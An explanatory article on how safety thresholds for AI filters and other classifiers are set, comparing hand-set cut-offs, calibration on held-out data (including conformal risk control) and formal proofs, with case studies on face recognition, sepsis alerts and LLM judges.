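# Setting safety thresholds for AI systems: judgement, calibration on data, and formal guarantees

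## What is a safety threshold, and what are the three ways of setting one?

A safety threshold is the cut-off at which an AI system, or the organisation responsible for it, takes a protective step. A filter blocks a request if its score is high enough, a program passes on an answer only if confidence in it is above a certain level, and a developer holds back a model if a test result reaches a certain level. In each case, the threshold turns evidence that varies by degree into a yes-or-no decision. *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics* (Swets, 1992) describes thresholds in diagnosis in the same way.

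### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A public chatbot might use a second program, called a classifier, to screen requests before it answers them. The classifier gives each request a score between 0 and 1, and a higher score means the request is more likely to be harmful. The operator picks a threshold, λ, and the system flags and blocks every request that scores λ or higher. A lower threshold is safer because it blocks more requests.

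OpenAI offers developers a moderation tool that reads text and images and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of several categories, including harassment, self-harm and violence. Other systems score safety instead of harm, so the same reasoning applies with the direction reversed. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) studies a monitor that raises an alarm when the score falls below the threshold λ.

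The filter can go wrong in two ways. A miss is a harmful request that it does not flag, and a false alarm is a harmless request that it does. The miss rate is the share of all harmful requests that score below λ; the false-alarm rate is the share of all harmless requests that score λ or higher. Together the two rates make up the operating point of the system at that threshold. (Statisticians call the false-alarm rate the false-positive rate, and they often report the true-positive rate, which is one minus the miss rate.)

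Some invented scores show how the two rates change. Five harmful requests score 0.95, 0.85, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.30. Ten harmless ones score 0.75, 0.60, 0.45, 0.35, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02.

| Threshold λ | Harmful requests blocked (of 5) | Miss rate | Harmless requests blocked (of 10) | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2 | 60% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.65 | 3 | 40% | 1 | 10% |
| 0.50 | 4 | 20% | 2 | 20% |
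| 0.30 | 5 | 0% | 4 | 40% |

Each step down the table catches one more harmful request and blocks at least one more harmless one. No value of λ brings both rates to zero, because the scores of the two groups overlap. The harmless request that scored 0.75 might come from a novelist asking about poisons, and the harmful one that scored 0.30 might look like chemistry homework.

Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, illustrated the overlap with a test for glaucoma, an eye disease that usually goes with high pressure in the eye. In their simplified example, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. Better evidence narrows the overlap and reduces errors overall. Moving the cut-off leaves the overlap unchanged, so reducing one kind of error increases the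 other. In their second example, a radiologist who acts on a 5% probability of breast cancer might detect 80 of every 100 cancers and falsely alarm 20 of every 100 healthy women. Acting at 2% might detect 95 cancers but falsely alarm 50 healthy women. Which threshold is better depends on how much each outcome matters.

It also depends on how common the condition is, since both rates are shares within a group and don't measure the group's size. Suppose the chatbot receives a million requests a day and one in a thousand is harmful. At the operating point for λ = 0.50 in the table, the filter stops 800 harmful requests, lets 200 through, and blocks 199,800 harmless ones. When a group is large, even a small change in its rate can matter. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a security team that screens 50,000 emails a day, 1% of them phishing. A false-alarm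 rate of 1% sends about 500 legitimate emails to human analysts daily, and a rate of 1.5% sends about 750.

### Why a good ranking does not settle where to cut

Developers often summarise a classifier by a single number that does not depend on the choice of threshold. They move the threshold λ from the top of the scale to the bottom and plot, at each value, the share of harmful requests caught against the share of harmless requests blocked. This plot is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it, the AUROC, is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for random guessing. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. The invented scores form 50 pairs of one harmful and one harmless request. The harmful request scores higher in 43 of them, so the AUROC is 0.86.

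A high AUROC means that the ranking is good, but it leaves the choice of λ open, as Howard, Qi and Silva (2026) note in *Data, Numbers, and Geometry*, a tutorial on evaluating classifiers. Every row of the table above belongs to the same curve, with the same AUROC of 0.86. A high AUROC also doesn't establish that a classifier is good at the operating point its user needs. Suppose a second classifier scores the five harmful requests 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.84 and 0.82, two of the harmless ones 0.95 and 0.85, and the rest below 0.40. It also ranks 43 of the 50 pairs correctly, so its AUROC is the same. An operator who can accept two false alarms in ten harmless requests should prefer the second classifier, because it then catches all five harmful requests while the first catches four. An operator who can accept no false alarms should prefer the first, which still catches two harmful requests, because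 the second would need a cut-off above 0.95 and would catch none.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, point out that adding the same amount to every score also leaves the AUROC unchanged but can push harmless prompts over a fixed threshold. Lowering the scores can cause the opposite error, letting harmful prompts through. Halving every score in the first example preserves the ranking and the AUROC of 0.86, but the highest score falls to 0.475, so a filter with λ = 0.50 blocks nothing.

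The choice of threshold therefore depends on factors outside the ranking. Swets and colleagues name two: how often the condition occurs, and how the benefits of correct decisions compare with the damage from wrong ones. The operator should require less evidence before acting when the harm is more common or when catching it matters more.

### Two meanings of calibration

The word "calibration" has two senses in work on classifiers, and a system can have either without the other.

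In the older sense, calibration is a property of probabilities. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) gives the usual definition: among cases to which a model assigns the probability π, the proportion in which the event occurs should equal π. If the chatbot's classifier is calibrated in this sense, 70% of the requests it scores 0.70 are harmful. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) measures this in the classifiers that guard chatbots with the expected calibration error, an average of the gaps between stated confidence and observed frequency.

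Calibrated probabilities are useful, but a model that produces them can still be worthless as a filter. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the extreme case, a model that assigns the overall average to everyone. Five of the fifteen invented requests are harmful, so a classifier that scores every request at one third is perfectly calibrated, but any threshold on it blocks either everything or nothing. The error rates at a threshold also cannot be read from a calibrated probability. In the cancer illustration, the radiologist acts at a probability of 5% and still misses 20% of cancers.

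In the second sense, calibration means choosing the threshold λ from labelled examples that were not used in training, so that a stated error rate stays within a stated tolerance. This works with any score that tends to rise with harm, even one that isn't a probability. Calibrating on the halved scores, for example, halves λ and leaves the operating point unchanged.

Bista and colleagues compare the two senses of calibration. They note that standard corrections that bring a model's probabilities closer to observed frequencies don't guarantee the false-alarm rate at any given threshold. Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that compare a new case's score with the scores of held-out cases, is designed to provide such a guarantee. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) therefore treats conformal prediction as an alternative definition of calibration.

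### Judgement, held-out data and proof

The simplest way to set a threshold is to pick a number, λ, without any estimate of how often the resulting filter will err. The number may come from experience, a vendor's default or convention; according to *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), 0.5 is the common choice for models that guard chatbots. OpenAI's moderation tool returns a yes-or-no flag alongside its scores, and OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, which leaves the cut-off to them. A developer who tries several values and keeps the one that looks best is still setting the threshold by hand, because a good result on one batch of test cases does not guarantee a good result on the next. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying difficulty more generally: the user wants an outcome, such as harm below some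 level, but has to choose a setting and find out by trial and error what outcome it produces.

The second approach derives the setting from data to meet an outcome the user specifies. The user chooses which error to limit and supplies a tolerance α, the highest acceptable rate of that error, and a calibration set of held-out cases whose true labels are known. The stronger versions also require a failure probability δ. The method then returns a value of λ with a guarantee. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026), for instance, aims for a guardrail whose rate of missed attacks is at most α, with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data. If α is 5% and δ is 10%, the operator accepts that one in twenty harmful requests may get through, and also accepts a one-in-ten chance that the calibration set was an unlucky draw and the true miss rate at the chosen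 λ is above 5%. If a hundred operators each drew their own calibration set, at most about ten should end up with a threshold whose true miss rate exceeds the tolerance, and no operator could tell from the calibration set alone whether their threshold was one of these.

MAPIE's *Risk Control*, the manual page of a software library for this kind of calibration, cautions that a valid threshold may not exist for a given model and target. For example, no λ would give an operator zero misses and at most 10% false alarms on the fifteen invented requests. The guarantee also depends on an assumption about the data, usually that they are exchangeable, meaning that the order of the cases carries no information. If someone shuffled the calibration cases together with the future ones, nothing would show which were which. A random sample of a chatbot's traffic comes close to meeting this assumption if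 the traffic stays much the same, but harmful examples that the operator's staff wrote for calibration may not. Even ordinary records can be selective. Bista and colleagues observe that emails known to be legitimate have that label because a system cleared them automatically, an analyst reviewed them or a customer vouched for them, and none of these routes yields a random sample.

The third approach is proof. The operator supplies a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do, and a model of the environment, a mathematical description of the inputs and circumstances the system can meet. The proof then establishes that the specification holds for every case the model covers, or that the chance of a violation stays below a bound. Suppose the operator keeps a list of known harmful requests, the lowest of which scores 0.30, and wants to block them even when users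 swap words for synonyms from a fixed table. If a proof establishes that no permitted combination of swaps lowers a score by more than 0.10, then λ = 0.20 blocks every reworded version. It also blocks six of the ten harmless requests in the example. The proof needs no sample of traffic, but it does not cover rewordings outside the table. Howard and colleagues, writing about machine learning in mathematics, treat predictive accuracy and rigorous bounds as different kinds of evidence. One of their examples bounds how far a trained neural network departs from solving an equation over a whole interval, not only at the points tested.

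### Thresholds at run time and thresholds at release

The chatbot filter is a run-time threshold, which acts on single inputs or outputs while the system is in use. It applies one rule to a long series of similar cases, so its error rates, such as a miss rate of 5%, are frequencies that an operator can estimate by having people label a sample. Individual mistakes are often tolerable because the response to a flag need not be a refusal. Schirmer and colleagues mention halting the output, passing the case to a stronger checker, or calling in a human reviewer. A system may also use several thresholds on one score, with mild measures at the lower ones and blocking at the highest.

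Setting a threshold also requires defining what counts as one case. Schirmer and colleagues monitor an output as it unfolds and count a false alarm if the score of a safe sequence crosses the threshold at any step. A long conversation therefore has more chances of a false alarm than a single request, so a λ chosen for single requests may not suit whole conversations.

A release threshold governs a rare decision about a whole model. The score is a test result, such as the share of a set of dangerous tasks that the model can complete. If the score crosses the threshold, the developer adds safeguards or holds the model back. Developers of the most advanced models publish capability thresholds of this type. A miss is the release of a model that turns out to be dangerous, and a false alarm is a delay to one that would have done no harm.

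The same vocabulary applies to decisions about releasing a model, but the statistics apply only in part. A developer can measure a model's score quite precisely by running hundreds of test tasks. It is still uncertain whether a model with that score would cause serious harm in the world. Calibrating that link would require a large set of comparable past releases with known outcomes, which no developer has. Even with such a set, a tolerance of one dangerous release in twenty would be hard to defend. Filters are still needed after a careful release decision because, as Schirmer and colleagues argue, evaluation before deployment cannot account for every prompt that users will write.

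## How are thresholds set by hand, and how well do they hold?

People who set a threshold by hand usually keep the software's default, follow the vendor's recommendation, agree on a round figure, add a safety margin to an existing number, or try several values until the results look acceptable.

### What each route uses and ignores

A default threshold of 0.5 is suitable when scores are calibrated probabilities and the operator considers missing a harmful item as bad as flagging a harmless one. With calibrated scores, an item that scores 0.5 or more is at least as likely to be harmful as harmless. But classifiers can distribute their scores differently, so two with the same AUROC can miss different shares of harmful items at 0.5.

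A vendor's recommended threshold can be based on far more testing than one customer could do. But the vendor ran those tests on its own data, for the uses it had in mind. A customer with darker photographs or a larger database will get different error rates at the same setting. If a smaller share of a customer's cases are harmful, false alarms will make up more of what the system flags.

Experts who agree on a round number for a threshold know how serious each kind of mistake is, but they may know much less about the score. Suppose a panel wants to act only when it is 90% sure that an item is harmful, and sets the threshold λ at 0.90. The panel is assuming that 90% of items scoring 0.90 are harmful, which it can't confirm by discussion.

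A safety margin moves the cut-off in the cautious direction to allow for what the people choosing it don't know. A margin of the same size on the score scale can improve safety a lot or not at all. Suppose the chatbot operator lowers λ from 0.50 to 0.40 as a precaution. No harmful request in the example scores between those values, so the miss rate stays at 20%, but the filter now also blocks the harmless request that scored 0.45. The operator would have to lower λ to 0.30 to catch the last harmful request.

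Tuning by trial is easy to mistake for calibration because it uses real results. An operator who tries several values on the fifteen requests will find that λ = 0.30 lets nothing harmful through. But only five of those requests are harmful, and a filter that misses 45% of all harmful requests would still catch all five about one time in twenty. Trying many values and keeping the best one makes the result even less reliable, because the value is chosen partly for how it happens to fit the sample.

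### Amazon's default for face recognition

In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US civil-rights organisation, published a test of Rekognition, a face-recognition service that Amazon sells to the public. The ACLU loaded 25,000 arrest photographs into the service and searched them for the face of every member of Congress, using Amazon's default match settings (*Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*). The default counted any pair of faces with a confidence of 80% or more as a match, according to Suppe (2018), *Amazon's facial recognition tool misidentified 28 members of Congress in ACLU test*.

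Amazon's facial recognition service falsely matched 28 of the 535 members of Congress, just over 5%, with mugshots of other people (Biometric Update, *Amazon facial recognition falsely matched 28 in Congress with mugshots*). People of colour made up 39% of the false matches but only 20% of Congress (Connecticut Public, 2018).

Amazon replied that the ACLU should have changed the setting. Connecticut Public quoted a spokeswoman who said 80% confidence was acceptable for photos of hot dogs, chairs and animals, but not for identifying people. The company recommended 95% instead, according to Courthouse News. The ACLU then pointed to a page on Amazon's website that showed an 80% confidence score for "Face-Based User Verification".

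Verifying a user normally means comparing one face with one stored photograph, whereas the ACLU's test compared each face with 25,000, or about 13 million comparisons in all. If each of the 28 misidentified members matched a single wrong photograph, the service erred about once in 480,000 comparisons, which was enough to misidentify one member in twenty. A threshold that works for checking an employee's face at a door can therefore produce many false matches in a police search.

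Amazon's 95% threshold was also set by hand. The ACLU searched at only one setting, so we can't tell from its results how many false matches would have disappeared at 95%, or how many true matches a police force would have lost. After the test, two of the misidentified members of Congress, John Lewis and Jimmy Gomez, demanded a meeting with Amazon's chief executive, and the ACLU called on Congress to suspend police use of the technology.

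### The match threshold in British police searches

When British police have a picture of an unknown suspect, such as one from a security camera or doorbell, they can compare it with custody photographs in the Police National Database. *Summary* (2025), published by the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, reports about 19 million photographs and 25,000 searches a month. The software returns the photographs whose similarity to the picture exceeds a match threshold. A miss leaves a suspect unidentified, and a false alarm puts the wrong person's photograph in front of an investigator. As in the chatbot example, a lower threshold flags more people, but here it is not clearly safer, because the people flagged may be innocent.

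The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested Cognitec's facial recognition software. Its *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes searches against about 180,000 reference photographs, 3,513 for people who were in the reference set and 3,914 for people who were not. With no threshold, the correct photograph came first in all but three of the 3,513 searches. At a threshold of 0.9, the software found the right person in 91.9% of those searches and made no false matches. At 0.8 it made false matches, far more often for some groups than for others.

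| Group | Searches with a false match at 0.8 | Searches with a false match at 0.9 | Correct person found at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 0% | 91% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 0% | 98% |
| Black | 5.5% | 0% | 87% |

The three groups differ in false alarms at the 0.8 setting and in misses at 0.9. At 0.8, Black women had the highest false match rate the laboratory reported (9.9% of searches), compared with 0.4% for Black men. The rate was also higher for people aged 21 to 29 (5.2%) than for those over 41 (0.1%).

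The system probably performs worse in ordinary use than it did in the test. The police database is about a hundred times larger than the test's reference set, and searching more photographs produces more false matches. For example, Computer Weekly reports that another product, NEC's NeoFace, falsely matches one person in 60,000 against a list of 1,000 faces and one in 6,000 against a list of 10,000. The test photographs, taken of volunteers, were also mostly of good quality. The laboratory notes that scores shift with image quality, so the threshold may need adjusting for each use.

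Police chiefs had known about the bias for more than a year before the laboratory's report came out. An earlier review by the laboratory reached them in September 2024, according to Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, then ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. The council reversed the order a month later, after forces complained that it produced fewer investigative leads. The council's documents show that the higher threshold had cut the share of searches with a potential match from 56% to 14%.

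Three quarters of the searches that used to produce a match no longer did. These figures don't show how many of the lost matches were correct, so they can't settle whether the change was a mistake. Forces could see at once that they had fewer leads, but to learn how many false matches they had avoided, they would have needed to follow up each match and record the result. A later inspection suggests that they seldom had such records. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports that forces generally could not show clear improvements in performance from the searches.

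The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use. But the Home Office states that, at the operational setting, the software returned the true match in over 99% of the test searches where one existed. At 0.9 the figure was 91.9%, so the operational threshold must be below 0.9.

The Home Office defends that choice on the grounds that a trained operator and an investigating officer must both examine a potential match, which the police treat as intelligence, not evidence. According to the council documents that Wilding and Boffey saw, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025. Human review is a reasonable argument for a loose threshold, since reviewers can discard a false match but can't recover a true one that never appears, but it depends on how well they review the matches. LBC's *Police custody photos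 wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that in 2026 the police inspectorate found a small number of cases in which officers had relied too heavily on the software, and that 22 forces had submitted incomplete returns, or none, on their audits of search files. In its own announcement, *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, the inspectorate, HMICFRS, acknowledges steps to address bias but asks for more to reduce the risk of wrongful arrest.

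No outside body scrutinised the change of threshold either. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, first heard of the bias in late November 2025, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). By then the lower threshold had been back in force for about a year. In response to the inspectorate's report, the campaign group Big Brother Watch objected that police were still using the algorithm at biased settings.

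Better software would make the choice easier. The laboratory tested an old version, and the vendor had since reduced the software's error rates, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office has bought a different algorithm, which it says can run at settings with no significant variation between groups. In 2026, it planned to make the algorithm available to police in 2027, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*.

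Some defaults hold up. London's Metropolitan Police ran NeoFace on live cameras at the vendor's default of 0.6, and the National Physical Laboratory found no statistically significant difference between groups at that setting. ID Tech reports that a significant imbalance appeared at 0.58 and below. The default was a good choice, but it took a test to show that, and to show that a slightly lower threshold would have been worse.

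### An alert threshold for sepsis

Epic, a US maker of hospital software, supplies a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals choose the score at which staff receive an alert. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) checked the model against the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, including 2,552 in which patients developed sepsis. The alert threshold was 6, within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8.

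At that threshold the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%). It also raised alerts for about 17% of the patients without sepsis. Because sepsis was uncommon, only 12% of the 6,971 alerts were correct. In those cases clinicians had often already spotted the sepsis, and the alerts identified just 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

Changing the threshold would mostly have exchanged misses for false alarms, because the model's AUROC in Michigan was only 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, later obtained an AUROC of 0.62 at the same university. When they left out scores that the model produced after clinicians had recognised the illness, the AUROC fell to 0.47, no better than guessing. A hospital could have found the two-thirds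 miss rate before its staff received any alerts by testing the recommended range of thresholds on its own past records.

### Hand-set and calibrated thresholds on the same task

The field cases can't show what a calibrated threshold would have achieved in the same place. A few experiments have made that comparison directly.

In *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), Ren and colleagues describe KnowNo, a method for deciding when a robot should ask a person for help. A language model proposes several possible next steps and assigns a probability to each. KnowNo keeps every step whose probability clears a cut-off calibrated on held-out tasks. The robot carries out the step if only one remains and asks a person if several do. A simpler rule keeps the most likely steps until their probabilities add up to the target success rate, but it can't guarantee that rate because the model's probabilities may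 be wrong. KnowNo reached its targets with 10 to 24% less human help than the methods Ren and colleagues compared it with.

Later experiments used language models as judges. A judge reads a question and two answers and picks the better one, which saves paying people to do it. It also gives a confidence score. The system accepts the verdict if the score is at or above the threshold λ, and otherwise gives no verdict or passes the question to a stronger model. The user wants accepted verdicts to agree with human preferences at some target rate, such as 85%.

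Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, compared three ways of choosing λ:

- The hand-set rule put λ equal to the target, so a target of 85% meant accepting verdicts with a confidence of 0.85 or more.
- The tuned rule took the lowest λ at which the error rate on the labelled examples was within the tolerance.
- The calibrated method added a statistical test, with a failure probability δ of 10%, to allow for an unlucky set of examples.

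They repeated each experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data, generally with 500 labelled examples for calibration, and counted the runs in which accepted verdicts met the target on the remaining examples. In the results below, the first two rules use GPT-4 as the only judge, while the calibrated method starts with cheaper models and moves to GPT-4 when their confidence is too low.

| Data and target agreement | Hand-set | Tuned | Calibrated |
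|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (summaries), 90% | 42.0% of runs | 47.5% | 90.8% |
| ChatArena (chatbot answers), 85% | 0.1% | 54.4% | 91.0% |
| Auto-J (mixed test set), 80% | 2.4% | 56.5% | 90.2% |

The hand-set rule failed because the judges were overconfident. On another set of chatbot answers, GPT-4's confidence differed from its rate of agreement with people by an average of about 22 percentage points. On ChatArena, where GPT-4 agreed with people 77.8% of the time overall, a cut-off of 0.85 accepted 95% of its verdicts, so it removed too few doubtful ones to raise agreement to 85%.

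The tuned rule used the same kind of labelled data as the calibrated method and still failed about half the time. This is roughly what one should expect, because the rule stops where the sample only just meets the target, so the true error rate is about as likely to be above the tolerance as below it. The calibrated method's statistical test requires a better result on the sample before it accepts a cut-off. On ChatArena, this stricter requirement did not reduce the share of questions judged, which was 63% for the calibrated system and 61% for the tuned one.

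Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on four datasets in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* and found less clear-cut results. Their target was 85%, again with 500 calibration examples, 1,000 splits and a failure probability of 10%. Each of their two sequences of judges ran from a small model to a large one. They also trained a small neural network to produce a better confidence score, and calibrating on that score gave the highest success rates in the study.

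| Dataset | Hand-set, first sequence | Best calibrated, first sequence | Hand-set, second sequence | Best calibrated, second sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (following instructions) | 0% | 94.8% | 0% | 82.1% |
| HH-RLHF (helpful and harmless answers) | 0% | 51.6% | 0% | 42.8% |
| Chatbot Arena (open conversation) | 36.1% | 92.7% | 12.6% | 77.9% |
| TL;DR (summaries) | 31.8% | 79.2% | 12.7% | 64.3% |

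Calibration beat the hand-set rule by a wide margin in every setting. But with δ at 10%, the calibrated method should succeed in at least 90% of runs, and it did so in only two of the eight settings. It also gave fewer verdicts, judging 38% of the questions on AlpacaEval with the first sequence, compared with 75% for the hand-set rule. The size of the gap calls for some caution, because it is unclear which models the hand-set rule was applied to. The study's text gives GPT-4 as the judge, but the rule's results differ between the two sequences.

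Jin and colleagues attribute the shortfalls to confidence scores that don't rise steadily with human agreement. Their results on HH-RLHF partly support this. The judges' raw probabilities barely separated good verdicts from bad ones, with an AUROC of about 0.53 to 0.55 for the three judges in the main comparison. A threshold calibrated on those probabilities never met the target. The trained score raised the AUROC to between 0.68 and 0.71 and the success rate to 51.6%.

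The same explanation doesn't account for the difference between datasets. On AlpacaEval the trained score had an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.71, almost the same as on HH-RLHF, but the success rate was 94.8%. The explanation also fits poorly with the method, which tests the strictest cut-off first and moves down until one fails. An unreliable score should therefore make it stop early and accept fewer verdicts, rather than accept a bad cut-off in half of all runs. Some other condition of the guarantee may have failed on HH-RLHF, or the way successes were counted may have contributed, since a run with true agreement just above 85% can score below that on a finite test set by chance. The experiments did not separate these possibilities.

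### The case for judgement

The main practical obstacle to calibration is getting enough labelled examples. Jin and colleagues used 500 per dataset to calibrate, and about 3,000 more to train their confidence score. That is manageable when every example is informative, but much harder when harm is rare. If one chatbot request in a thousand is harmful, an operator who samples traffic at random must review about 500,000 requests to find 500 harmful ones. On the day of launch the operator has no traffic to sample, so someone has to guess the threshold, which is better than having no filter.

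People can also act on information that past examples don't contain. An operator may learn that a new way of disguising harmful requests is spreading, or that a school is about to give the chatbot to its pupils. Either is a good reason to lower λ immediately, but a calibration set from last month reflects neither. The police chiefs' council ordered a higher threshold in the same month that it learned of the bias, without waiting for a labelled sample of real searches. That was a sensible use of judgement, whether or not the council was right to reverse it later.

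Calibration also depends on judgement, since somebody chose the 85% target and the 10% failure probability in the experiments with judges. But those choices are about outcomes, which people can discuss. A doctor can say how many missed cases of sepsis would be too many, but has much less basis for choosing an alert threshold of 6 over 7.

A hand-set threshold is easiest to defend as a starting point that the operator then checks, but wrongly blocked requests are easier to detect than missed harmful ones. In the chatbot example with a million requests a day and λ = 0.50, the filter blocks about 200,000 harmless requests. Any small sample of blocked requests will reveal the problem, and users will complain anyway. The filter also passes some 800,000 requests, of which 200 are harmful, or about one in 4,000. An operator who reviews 1,000 passed requests has a 78% chance of finding no harmful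 ones. An operator who adjusts λ in response to complaints will therefore tend to raise it, and will see little sign of the extra misses.

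## How does calibration on held-out data work, and what does it promise?

Suppose that instead of waiting for complaints, the chatbot operator collects 1,000 requests that reviewers have confirmed as harmful and that were not used to train the classifier. The operator chooses a tolerance α of 1%, so the filter may miss at most one in a hundred harmful requests. Within that limit, the threshold λ should be as high as possible, because a higher threshold blocks fewer harmless requests.

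Once the 1,000 scores are sorted from lowest to highest, the operator can choose λ by counting misses. The filter flags everything that scores λ or more, so it catches all 1,000 if λ is the lowest score, misses one if λ is the second-lowest, misses two if λ is the third-lowest, and so on. An operator who simply matches the observed miss rate to the 1% tolerance accepts ten misses and sets λ to the eleventh-lowest score.

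That threshold is more likely than not to break the tolerance. Let q be the score below which exactly 1% of all harmful requests fall, including those nobody has collected. The true miss rate is above 1% whenever λ is above q. The eleventh-lowest score is above q whenever ten or fewer of the 1,000 requests scored below q. Each request had a 1% chance of scoring below q, so the number that did follows a binomial distribution, Bin(1000, 0.01), and the chance of ten or fewer is

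P(Bin(1000, 0.01) ≤ 10) = Σ C(1000, i) · 0.01^i · 0.99^(1000−i), for i from 0 to 10, ≈ 0.58.

For any number of permitted misses k, if λ is set as high as k allows, the chance that the true miss rate exceeds 1% is P(Bin(1000, 0.01) ≤ k). This assumes that no two scores tie and that the requests are independent draws from the same source as future ones. Calibration methods use a smaller k than the matching rule, and how much smaller depends on the guarantee they offer.

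### Conformal risk control: a limit on the average

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed from the late 1990s, originally produced sets of answers. An image classifier, for example, returns a set of labels instead of just one, and the set contains the correct label with probability at least 1 − α. The robot planner KnowNo produces a set of this kind, made up of the steps it keeps under consideration.

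If the 1,000 calibration cases and a new harmful request are exchangeable, the new request's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking. If λ is set at the tenth-lowest calibration score, the filter misses the new request only if its score takes one of the ten lowest places, which has a probability of 10/1,001, or just under 1%.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the idea to errors that come in degrees, such as the fraction of a tumour that a program fails to mark on a scan. Each case has a loss between 0 and 1, and R̂(λ) is the average loss on the n calibration cases at threshold λ. In the direction of the chatbot example, where a lower threshold is safer, the rule is to choose the highest λ for which

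(n · R̂(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, n · R̂(λ) is the number of misses in the calibration set. With 1,000 requests and α = 1%, the number of misses plus one must be at most 10.01, so the rule allows up to nine misses. If the largest possible loss is B rather than 1, B replaces the added 1.

The proof compares the operator with an imaginary one who can also see the next harmful request's score. The imaginary operator picks the highest threshold that misses at most 1% of the 1,001 requests, which means at most ten. The real operator can't see the last score, so the formula counts that request as a miss in advance. The real threshold is therefore never higher than the imaginary one, and a lower threshold never misses more. The imaginary threshold doesn't depend on which of the 1,001 scores came last, and exchangeability makes the next request's score equally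 likely to be any of them. The imaginary threshold therefore has at most a 10/1,001 chance of missing the next request, and the same limit applies to the real one.

Apart from exchangeability, the proof assumes that a safer threshold never increases the loss on any case. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct losses that violate this condition by moving up and down with λ, and for which the rule's expected loss comes arbitrarily close to the maximum, whatever α the user chose. They restore the guarantee by replacing the loss at each λ with the worst loss at that threshold or any safer one, but the result can be very cautious if the loss moves up and down a lot. The guarantee also requires the safest setting to meet the tolerance, as blocking everything does when the loss measures misses.

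When the conditions hold, the rule is only slightly stricter than it needs to be. If the cases are independent and the losses vary smoothly enough, the expected loss is at least α − 2/(n + 1). With 1,000 cases and α = 1%, this lower bound is 0.8%.

The limit applies to the average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. In the example, the average true miss rate is 0.999%, but the formula above with k = 9 gives a 46% chance that a particular threshold has a true miss rate above 1%. The excess is usually small, and only about one operator in twenty would have a true miss rate above 1.6%.

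The experiments show the same spread. Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrated a program that outlines polyps in images of the gut, using 1,000 images and a 10% tolerance for the share of polyp pixels missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the share missed on the remaining 781 images averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results were roughly bell-shaped, about 45% of the splits exceeded 10%. Some of that spread comes from the limited number of test images. In a larger experiment, with 30,000 calibration images and a 5% tolerance on a different loss, the average was 4.99% and the standard deviation only 0.11 percentage points.

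### An upper confidence bound: a limit that holds for most calibration sets

An operator who calibrates once and uses the result for a year may want more than an average. The second procedure estimates the highest plausible value of the true error rate at each threshold and requires it to meet the tolerance. MAPIE's manual calls the general method risk-controlling prediction sets and credits it to Bates and colleagues (2021). In a closely related problem, Neyman–Pearson classification, the user limits the more serious of two errors and minimizes the other within that limit.

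The pessimistic figure is an upper confidence bound, U(λ). For any one threshold λ, the true error rate is at most U(λ), except with probability δ. The chosen threshold is the highest λ for which U is at most α both there and at every safer threshold.

For misses, the operator can calculate the bound exactly. U is the miss rate at which the observed number of misses or fewer has probability δ. With δ = 5%, four misses in 1,000 give a bound of 0.91%, and five give 1.05%. The operator can therefore allow four, which puts λ at the fifth-lowest score. The chance that the true miss rate exceeds 1% is then P(Bin(1000, 0.01) ≤ 4), or 2.9%. This is below 5% because misses come in whole numbers, and allowing a fifth would raise the chance to 6.6%.

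The rule needs no correction for checking many thresholds, even though each bound has its own chance of being wrong, because the true miss rate only rises as λ rises and so crosses 1% at a single point. To choose a threshold above that point, the operator must have found an acceptable bound at every lower threshold, including one just past the crossing. The procedure therefore fails only if the bound just past the crossing is wrong, which has probability at most δ.

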